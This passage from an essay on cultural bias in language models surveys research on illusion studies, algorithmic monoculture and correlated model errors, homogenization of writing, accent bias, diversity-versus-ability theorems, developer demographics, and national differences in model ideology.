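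The old data are also less consistent than textbooks suggest. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Urális and Sholagas, two forest peoples of India, experienced the illusion more strongly than English people did. Amir and Firestone say that Segall's team used practices that researchers now consider unsound, such as discarding inconvenient data.

Henrich and colleagues object that the study of the blind children was tiny and its measure crude. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children guessing at random would all pick the expected line only once in 512 attempts. This is a good answer to the claim that people must grow up among buildings to see the illusion at all. It doesn't settle whether the illusion's strength varies between populations, because the children only had to say which line looked longer.

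The wider dispute over vision is unresolved. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. It reports profound differences on several other illusions, including some that psychologists had assumed were universal. Researchers have begun similar arguments about executive functions, the skills people use to control their attention and impulses (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*).

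Language models answer in words, so evidence about how people describe and explain things matters more for them than evidence about visual illusions. The case for cultural differences is also better in description and explanation. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports that the psychologist Michael Frank and his team compared Americans with Chinese people on a range of tasks. They found no strong difference on an illusion about the size of circles. But when participants described a picture they had just seen, Chinese people said more about the background and Americans more about the objects in front. Frank said that the tasks showing differences tended to involve verbal description and slow, effortful reasoning. People also use language models for these kinds of tasks.

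The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who had argued for keeping psychology WEIRD in a popular essay, made a similar distinction when a reader challenged him. He said he had meant lower-level processes, and that culture clearly shapes the higher-level processes studied in social psychology.

Even so, "East" and "West" may be the wrong groups to compare. *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (University of the Philippines, 2026) describes a project that tested almost a thousand people in 11 countries on whether they more readily noticed a whole pattern or its parts. The project found no clear division between Eastern and Western countries, and Filipinos performed much like Slovaks. The tests were visual, so the result does not directly contradict findings from word triads, but it makes it risky to treat holistic thinking as a single trait that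 shows up in everything a population does.

The triad task has its own problems. *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests* describes such tasks as unstandardized. Researchers usually invent their own items and treat them as valid if they produce the expected cultural pattern. This is close to circular, because a set of triads that showed no difference between Americans and Chinese people would look like a bad test rather than evidence against the theory.

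The same article cites work by Na and colleagues on the reliability of a group of these tasks. Internal consistency, which measures whether a test's items give similar results, ranged from .24 to .96, where 1 is perfect. When people took four of the tasks twice, their first and second scores correlated between .47 and .70. At .47, the first score accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the second (.47² = .22).

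Low reliability matters more when judging individuals than when comparing nations, because random errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people. A model is closer to an individual. Researchers can remove the random error by asking it the same triads a thousand times, but repetition won't help if its answers depend on which triads they chose.

### Where one standard applies to everyone

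The strongest objection to this line of research is that good reasoning should not resemble any particular population's. A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, and a program either sorts a list correctly or doesn't. AI systems have now proved theorems that had been open for decades, and software can check such proofs step by step, whatever language the training text was in. If narrow training text seriously damaged models' ability to reason, it would be surprising for them to excel at mathematics and code.

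This objection holds for validity. In the argument about cigarettes, the conclusion follows from the premises, so a model that denies this in Chinese is making a mistake, and Chinese speakers deserve the right answer as much as anyone else. But one of the premises is false, and so is the conclusion. A user who asks whether to believe the argument needs to know that, not only that the logic is valid.

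Factual accuracy is an equally general standard, since a Nigerian and a British teacher could mark answers to factual questions with the same key. When models do worse on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain, they are making more factual errors rather than showing a Western style of thought.

People can check whether an answer is correct only after someone has decided what to ask. A program may pass every test and still reject an Indonesian customer who has only one name, because its developers assumed that everyone has a surname. They left out people without surnames because that case did not seem relevant to them, and neither checking the code's logic nor running their tests would have revealed the omission.

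Much of the advice people seek from assistants is like this. Suppose the nurse in Nairobi receives two replies with the same correct facts about salaries, visas and the cost of care for her father, but one is built around the job and the other around her family. They give her obligations different moral weight, and there is no answer key to settle which is right. Either approach can still produce a bad reply if the facts are wrong, for example if the reply built around her family assumes that her father's treatment is free when it isn't.

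The late employee is a harder case because there is a true answer, but the manager has not given enough information to find it. An assistant that suggests laziness first is guessing, and so is one that suggests the bus timetable first. Here, a cultural default could affect what happens to a real person. Neither guess is a good reason to discipline him, and a better reply would tell the manager to ask him why he is late.

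## What happens when many people rely on the same models?

A manager who wrongly assumes that a late employee is lazy affects one small team. If thousands of managers ask the same AI assistant and it suggests laziness first, the same wrong guess reaches thousands of workplaces. Human advisers guess wrong too, but they tend to make different mistakes from one another. Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop and can all lose it to the same disease.

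### How one error becomes everybody's

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being rejected everywhere (0.2⁵). If all five use the same model, they reject the same applicants, so the chance rises to 20% even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved with a simple model that employers can lose as well. Two firms, going in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

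In a simplified case, two firms each hire one of three candidates. Ana would be worth 10 to whichever firm hires her, Ben 2 and Carl nothing. Human evaluators rank Ana last 40% of the time and otherwise rank everyone correctly. An algorithm makes the same mistake 20% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, Ana goes unhired 20% of the time. If they use separate human evaluators, she goes unhired only when both evaluators rank her last, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). One firm always hires Ben, so the firms together gain 10 on average with the algorithm and 10.4 without it. Yet if one firm gives up the algorithm while the other keeps it, the average gain of the firm that gives it up falls from 5 to 4.8.

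Relying on the same algorithm isn't always harmful. In this example, an algorithm that overlooked Ana less than 16% of the time would do better than the two evaluators. Other theoretical work is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on how much a hiring market of the kind it models can lose, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that agreement between rankings makes the outcome more efficient, but that inequality may grow if rankings agree more about one group of applicants than another.

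### Would using different models help?

Employers could avoid sharing one model's mistakes by choosing different models, provided those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

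They also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). However, the firms were all filling the same job, so some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case every firm was right to reject them.

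A problem with most of this research is that models can agree for reasons other than copying or shared training. For example, some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two leaderboards, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer choice. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But a question may look difficult only because similar models all fail it, in which case the adjustment hides the similarity it should measure. Jo and colleagues, two of whom helped to write the earlier papers on monoculture, say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

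Forecasting has a similar difficulty. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro takes as evidence that consulting all three is little better than consulting one. But this correlation would be high even for forecasters with nothing in common. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be wrong by the same amount and in the same direction on each one. Spiro's figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters comes from earlier research, and a fair comparison would need human and model errors on the same questions.

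### Advice on personal dilemmas

For advice, a shared slant may matter more than a shared mistake. Jeripity Venkata's audit put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. In one, which is close to the dilemma of the nurse in Nairobi, an eldest child is offered a job abroad while their ageing parents need support. The prompts were in English or a local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India."

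Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit compared each score with a norm from the World Values Survey. For arranged marriage, for example, the norm was the country's attitude to divorce. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the norms. The gap was widest on women's careers after marriage (1.85 points). On whether to challenge a manager, however, the advice was slightly more deferential than the norms.

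The audit's published tables give figures for individual countries. The averages below are calculated from those figures, so small differences are due to rounding.

| Users' country | Average score of the advice | Average survey norm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The models did adapt to some users. Indians received advice close to the middle of the scale, well below the American score. But Americans also received advice more individualist than their own country's norm, by almost as much as Indians did, so a preference for Western values can't fully explain the results. The wording of the dilemmas may also contribute, because several of the imaginary users say what they want. For example, the wife whose husband expects her to stop working writes that she doesn't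 want to give up her career, so a reply that takes her side will count as individualist.

Japan's negative gap is probably an artefact. Its norm was 5.00, the maximum score, on four of the ten dilemmas, so advice on those could not score above the norm. Users from Japan also received advice with almost exactly the same average score as users from Mexico. Jeripity Venkata instead attributes the gap to outdated stereotypes of Japan as a group-oriented society.

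The norms are doubtful. According to the audit, a norm of 1.00 or 5.00 means that a country's average was at the end of the survey's scale, which would require every respondent to choose the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the scale to fit the most extreme countries, so a 5.00 means only "highest in the group". Another reason for doubt is that the published norms show Indians as more accepting of divorce than Americans. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and no people checked the models' scores or answered the dilemmas.

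The sizes of these gaps are therefore unreliable. There is better evidence that the models favour personal choice in general, because that finding doesn't depend on the survey. One of the scoring models gave the answers about 4.5 out of 5 for promoting autonomy. Nobody has tested whether advice from a Nigerian uncle or an American friend would have scored much lower, or how often people follow such advice.

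Users can ask for a different perspective, but the effect is unpredictable. Adding "I am from Mexico" to prompts in Spanish lowered the average score from 4.05 to 3.52, while adding "I am from Brazil" to prompts in Portuguese raised it from 4.10 to 4.27.

### Measuring homogenization

Homogenization is a loss of variety in what models produce, or in what people write and think after using them. One simple measure is mean pairwise similarity. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For two lists **u** and **v**, the cosine similarity is

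cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) ÷ (|**u**| × |**v**|)

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction, and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Researchers calculate it for every pair of texts and take the average. If three essays have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.6. Homogenization would raise this average.

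In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to more than 70 models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time called it a river.

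These numbers are high partly because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them fairly similar whatever they say. Answers to unrelated requests, the original point of comparison, score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated this effect by comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected using a setting meant to increase variety. The models do seem to repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that unrelated requests are not a proper baseline.

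In a reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models still compared time to a river, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They point out that people have made this comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Nobody can tell without human answers to the same request. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on other creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

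Prompts can increase variety somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

Similar answers from models matter more if people adopt them. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short pieces in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could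 accept by pressing a key.

The average similarity between an Indian's piece and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the Americans' writing moved towards the Indians', although both shifts were small. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the leave requests, which rarely mention anything obviously Indian or American, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

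The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food, and Christmas first for the festival. Most people ignored these suggestions. The share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly changed (3 of 24 without suggestions, 5 of 36 with them). The details people wrote changed more. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who had suggestions wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

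The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than any audit of a model's answers. But the statistics are weaker than they look, because the comparison of 0.48 with 0.54 treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent. The essays came from 118 people, and one unusual essay affects dozens of pairs. About half the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays came from GPT-4o, so some convergence was almost guaranteed. Participants earned $2 for the session, which gave them little reason to resist an easy suggestion. The experiment shows that texts became more alike while the tool was on, but it did not test how anybody wrote or thought afterwards.

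*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews several other experiments with similar results. People who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas and described them in more detail, but their ideas were more alike. Less experienced writers benefited most. An individual can therefore be right to use the tool even if the group ends up with less variety. The paper also describes research in which people's writing revealed less about their politics, personality, age and gender after models polished it.

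That last effect can be welcome. Sourati and colleagues accept that a more standard style can protect privacy and reduce prejudice against people who write in a non-standard dialect, and that too much variety makes it harder for people to coordinate. An immigrant applying for a job may be glad that her letter no longer sounds foreign. But polishing can remove useful signals, such as the simplified and repetitive sentences that may be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease.

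### The feedback loop

Sourati and colleagues think these effects could build on themselves, with models writing text that favours common patterns, people absorbing those patterns and publishing more of them, and developers training new models on the result. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* quotes Morteza Dehghani, who co-wrote the review, describing the same cycle. Both articles present the opinions of an overlapping group of researchers, and neither measures the whole cycle.

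A calculation shows which step matters most. Suppose again that 10% of the brides in a corpus wear red, that the assistant always writes "white", and that it produces a fifth of all new text. If people go on writing about red dresses as often as before, red falls to 8% of the next corpus and stays there. If people instead copy the mixture they read, red loses another fifth of its share in every round:

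| Round of training | People write as before | People copy what they read |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 8% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 8% | 1.1% |

A lasting decline therefore requires people to write differently even when they are not using a model. Researchers know least about that step. Developers could also interrupt the loop by filtering out machine-written text or giving older text more weight.

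### Who gets worse service

People who rely on the same model don't all get the same quality of help. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indian participants and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the Indian participants accepted more suggestions and had to correct them in more of their essays, so each suggestion helped them less. The paper's summary says that Americans gained more from AI, but this is true only of the gain per suggestion.

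A speaker's accent can affect how helpful a speech model's answers are. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared three such models' answers to speakers with six accents. When a judge model chose the more helpful of two answers, it picked the answer to an Eastern European speaker 31.6% of the time, and that answer lost more often than it won against every other accent. In one of the three models, helpfulness differed by 0.59 points on a five-point scale between Southern British and Eastern European speakers. In the best model, the range across accents was 0.14 points. The researchers also collected rankings from people.

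The models were equally polite to everyone, and 88% of respectfulness comparisons were ties. A user could easily notice rudeness, but someone who gets slightly worse advice in a friendly tone has nothing to compare it with.

*VIBE* (2026) also found that accents made the most difference when people asked for advice. Its results were similar on a second set of recordings, and the models most biased on the first set tended to be most biased on the second. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the second set had only 24 speakers. These early studies cover a few models, and the gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

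Safety measures can also protect some users less well than others. If developers write and test them mainly in English, they may not notice that a model sends a user in Nairobi to an American helpline, or misses signs of distress in another language. A fault like this would affect every speaker of that language who uses the model.

### Lasting effects on thought

Most of the experiments last a single session, and Sourati and colleagues say the field lacks studies that follow people's memory and reasoning over time. A one-hour experiment cannot show whether someone who accepts a suggested phrase will come to prefer it or never use it again.

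Outside the laboratory, Spiro compared community forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus from just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from the following February, using 179 questions that were open at the launch. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but people's general progress towards the truth could explain all of the movement. This is only weak evidence that models have no influence, because the study had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered only the first few months after the launch, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

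A better test would compare how people write and reason without help before and after years of using models, and include similar people who don't use them for comparison. Such non-users are becoming harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small comparison with their models, but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

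## Does it matter who the developers are?

A company could hire many more women and engineers from Africa and Latin America without changing how its models behave. Wider hiring would still spread well-paid jobs more fairly. But critics who expect it to produce better AI assume that developers from different backgrounds would build different systems. Most of the research relevant to this assumption is about gender, ethnicity or country.

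### Why background might matter

In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), the philosopher Sandra Harding defended standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they can easily find out, and that people with little power sometimes have an advantage. For example, a live-in maid knows her own family's life and has to understand her employer's habits to keep her job. Her employer can manage knowing almost nothing about the maid's family. Harding concluded that researchers should start from the lives of people whom existing institutions serve badly, and should examine their own assumptions as carefully as their evidence.

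Harding thought that people develop a standpoint by working out, usually together, why their circumstances are as they are, rather than being born with one. Standpoint theory therefore doesn't predict that any given woman a company hires will write fairer code than her male colleagues.

The philosopher of science Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence supports a conclusion only together with background assumptions. Suppose a company finds that users rate shorter answers higher. It can conclude that shorter answers are better only if it assumes that people give the highest ratings to the answers that help them most. If everyone on the team shares that assumption, probably nobody will notice it.

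Longino therefore treated objectivity as a property of communities. A community becomes more objective when it has public places for criticism, changes its views in response, shares some standards for judging arguments, and takes qualified critics seriously whatever their status. On her account, hiring people with different outlooks does not make a company more objective if it then ignores them. The benefit of criticism should also appear in what a group produces together, even if no member is less biased than the others.

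### Can a varied team beat the ablest one?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, gave the argument about groups a mathematical form. They simulated teams of solvers searching for high values on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11, and checks the points that many steps ahead in turn. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its three jumps would reach one. The next solver then starts from that point, and the team finishes when no solver can find a higher value.

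If jumps can be up to 12 steps, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best individual solvers averaged 92.56, while teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places. The gap grew to about 2.6 points when Hong and Page allowed jumps of up to 20 steps, and shrank to about 0.9 when they kept the 12-step limit but doubled the team size.

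Choosing solvers at random reduced ability very little in this simulation. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. An employer choosing between real engineers usually faces a much wider range of ability.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that none always finds the best one, that somebody can improve any solution short of the best, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets these conditions. A problem has four possible solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Two of the solvers behave as follows:

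| Starting point | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| B | B | C |
| C | D | C |
| D | D | D |

Solver 1 alone scores an average of 0.75 over the four starting points, and Solver 2 alone scores about 0.69. Two copies of Solver 1 still score 0.75, because both get stuck at B. A team of Solver 1 and Solver 2 scores 1, because Solver 2 can move from B to C and Solver 1 can then move from C to D.

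In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The proof requires unlimited copies of each solver. Suppose there are six kinds. If you pick 50 solvers at random, you will almost certainly get all six kinds, and together they will find the best solution. If you pick the best 50 out of 10,000, you will almost certainly get 50 copies of the same one. An employer choosing among real applicants doesn't face that choice. Thompson also showed that the theorem fails if two solutions can have the same value, although an extra condition easily fixes this.

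Other researchers defended Hong and Page. One reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant to the validity of the theorem", but finds value in her argument about randomness. Thompson had repeated the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than a typical random team, so she concluded that randomness explained the original result. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* disputes this and calls for clearer measures of diversity. The original measure is crude because it compares solvers' numbers position by position, so a solver with the jumps 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one with 9, 5 and 6.

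Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reproduced the simulation with teams of nine, and the random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But they noticed that the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. Because the values around the circle were random, jumps that worked well on one circle were no better than others on the next, whereas an expert should be good at new problems of the same kind. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, some solvers did well on circle after circle, and teams of these experts usually beat more diverse ones.

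Whether ability or diversity matters more therefore depends on the task. Earlier research, summarized in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, suggests that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, and ability more when they solve hard technical problems. AI development includes both kinds of work. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when diversity matters more than ability.

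Using the theorem to argue for a more diverse AI workforce has two further problems. First, Hong and Page wrote about differences in how people approach problems, which they warned are not the same as differences in identity. They added that teams with members of different identities often have more conflict and less trust. Second, a workforce that mirrors the world's population is a different goal from a team with as many methods as possible, and *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they confuse such goals.

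Romaniega points out that the theorem also assumes every solver agrees on how good each solution is. That assumption is reasonable if a team wants to make a program run faster. But people disagree about the best advice for the nurse in Nairobi, so the theorem cannot show that a varied team would give an assistant better values.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested whether biased predictions come from the people who write the programs or from the data. About 400 machine-learning engineers took part. Most were students in a machine-learning course at a large American university, who did the experiment as a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. The students had an average of 1.2 years of work experience and the freelancers nearly four. The engineers were 71% men. Across both groups, 52% were East Asian, 28%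 White, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

Each engineer wrote a program to predict adults' scores on a maths test from the sort of biographical details that people give in a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. This produced 8.2 million predictions. The data came from an international survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

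| Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|
| Biased | None |
| Representative | None |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased | The reminder, plus a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples |

In their trial registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) described the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" that conformed to stereotypes about who is good at maths. Such a sample might include too many women with low scores and too many men with high ones. A program trained on it would learn that being a woman predicts a low score, even if the difference in the whole population were much smaller. Within each group, the researchers also randomly varied the rewards for accuracy.

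The researchers measured bias partly with an audit. They gave each program pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's gender. If a program predicted 270 points for the man and 262 for the woman, the eight-point difference could only come from gender. However, the audit would miss some kinds of unfairness, such as a program that ignored gender but marked people down for working part-time, even if most part-time workers were women. The audit did not vary ethnicity.

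Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers with representative data working longer and responding more to the rewards. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most of those given the guide didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

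Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. The same was true of engineers who did well on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. The result is more informative about women than about some minorities, because the percentages imply that around 116 of the engineers were women but only about 20 were Black or Latino, or roughly five in each of the four groups.

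The engineers' backgrounds did affect which mistakes they made. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially if they were men, so combining a man's predictions with a woman's gave more accurate results than combining two men's. This fits Longino's view that the benefit of variety belongs to the group. It does not directly test her theory, though, because the researchers averaged the predictions afterwards and the engineers did not criticize one another's work.

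VentureBeat corrected its headline and text after misinterpreting the findings. The corrected article still concluded that diverse teams would reduce the chance of "compounding biases". This conclusion confuses bias with error in general, and averaging affects the two very differently.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Suppose two programs are right on average, but their individual predictions miss by varying amounts. Call their errors *e*₁ and *e*₂. If both sets of errors have variance *v*, and the correlation between them is *r*, the variance of the averaged error is

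Var((*e*₁ + *e*₂) ÷ 2) = (*v* + *v* + 2*rv*) ÷ 4 = *v*(1 + *r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is 0.8, as it might be for two very similar engineers, the average has a variance of 0.9*v*, so adding the second program removes only a tenth of the variance. If *r* is 0.2, the variance falls to 0.6*v*. The individual programs are equally good in both cases, but averaging reduces the variance four times as much in the second. These correlations are only illustrations.

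Now suppose both programs also underestimate women's scores by *b* points. Their average will underestimate them by *b* points too, and its expected squared error for women will be

*b*² + *v*(1 + *r*) ÷ 2

If *v* is 100 and *b* is 10, each program has an expected squared error of 200. Averaging two programs with a correlation of 0.2 lowers this to 160, but the women's scores are still 10 points too low. Even with thousands of programs whose other errors were independent, the expected squared error would be at least 100. Averaging would remove a bias only if the programs were biased in opposite directions, so a company would have to find and correct the shared bias, for instance by collecting better data.

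Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, uses a related formula that holds for any set of guesses:

crowd error = average error − diversity

Here the crowd's guess is the average of everyone's guesses, error means squared error, and diversity is the average squared distance between each guess and the crowd's guess. If the right answer is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The crowd's guess is 11 and the diversity is 9, so the crowd's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1.

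More diversity does not always help. If the two people had guessed 10 and 30, diversity would have risen from 9 to 100, but the crowd's error would also have risen, from 1 to 100, because the average error would have grown by more than the diversity did. Romaniega makes the general point that ability and diversity do not play equal roles in this formula. A new member who sees things differently improves the estimate only if her guesses are also reasonably good.

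At commercial developers, many people usually work on a single model, discussing their choices and reviewing one another's code, rather than each training a model and averaging the results. Discussion may expose an assumption they share, as Longino hoped. It may also lead everyone to agree with the most senior person, which would remove the independent judgements that make averaging useful.

The experiment also left out the decisions through which developers probably have the most influence. The researchers chose the task, the data and the measure of success, which developers at a company would choose themselves. If biased data cause most of the bias, it matters who chooses the data. An engineer's background could affect what she chooses and whether she notices what is missing, even if it makes no difference once she has been given a dataset.

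### Who thinks to ask

Developers' backgrounds might affect AI partly through the questions they choose to study. Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at MIT, began testing face-analysis systems after face-detection software failed to detect her face. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru reported that three commercial systems misidentified the gender of lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women as much as 34.7% of the time. All three companies later released more accurate versions.

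Any competent engineer could have run that test, but Buolamwini's experience gave her a reason to think of it. She also worked at a university, so the companies improved their products in response to outside criticism, without first having to change who they employed.

Larger studies suggest that this link between identity and subject matter is common. In *Intersectional Inequalities in Science* (2022), Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues inferred American researchers' probable race and gender from their names and found that different groups were concentrated in different topics. *Gender Diversity in AI Research* (2019), by Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia, found that AI papers with at least one female author were more likely to deal with applied and social subjects, such as health and fairness.

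These correlations have several possible causes. A woman may study fairness because she has experienced unfair treatment, because her supervisor steered her towards it, or because that part of the field was more welcoming. Inferring race from names also introduces errors. But if experience explains even part of the link between researchers' identities and their topics, a more diverse group would probably study a wider range of problems.

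Other researchers may not use their findings, however. *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) examined the dissertations of about 1.2 million people who earned American doctorates between 1977 and 2015. Students from groups that were under-represented in their discipline connected concepts in new ways more often than other students, but later researchers were less likely to take up those connections. Longino warns about this failure because a community can't benefit from criticism or new ideas that it ignores.

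Research on ordinary workplaces also gives little reason to expect much from a team's composition alone. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 615 reports on team diversity and performance. The average correlations with performance were positive for demographic diversity, differences in job and training, and differences in how people think, but all were below 0.1, so each kind of diversity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance. Some teams may have gained a lot from diversity while others lost as much through conflict, leaving a small average. Most of these teams were not building AI, and measures of performance seldom include whether a product works equally well for people in Lagos and London.

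### Models from different countries

If developers' outlooks affect their models, models from different countries should differ. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models, including GPT-4o and others from the United States, China, Europe, Russia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It used the six official languages of the United Nations, but questioned each model only in those the model supported.

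Models often answer opinion surveys inconsistently, so Buyl and colleagues instead asked them to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as the American whistleblower Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labelled each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, to see which causes each model favoured. This method is closer to ordinary use than a survey, because people ask assistants who somebody is.

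The differences were large and mostly unsurprising. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Western models in general were relatively positive about people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. The answers also varied with the language of the question. When asked in Russian, for example, the models were relatively favourable to critics of the United States and the European Union.

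However, Buyl and colleagues inferred the ideology of the models' creators from the company and its location rather than measuring it, and they say they did not try to identify what caused the differences. Developers in different countries also train on different text, hire different raters (whose attitudes can change the labels they give), serve different customers and obey different laws.

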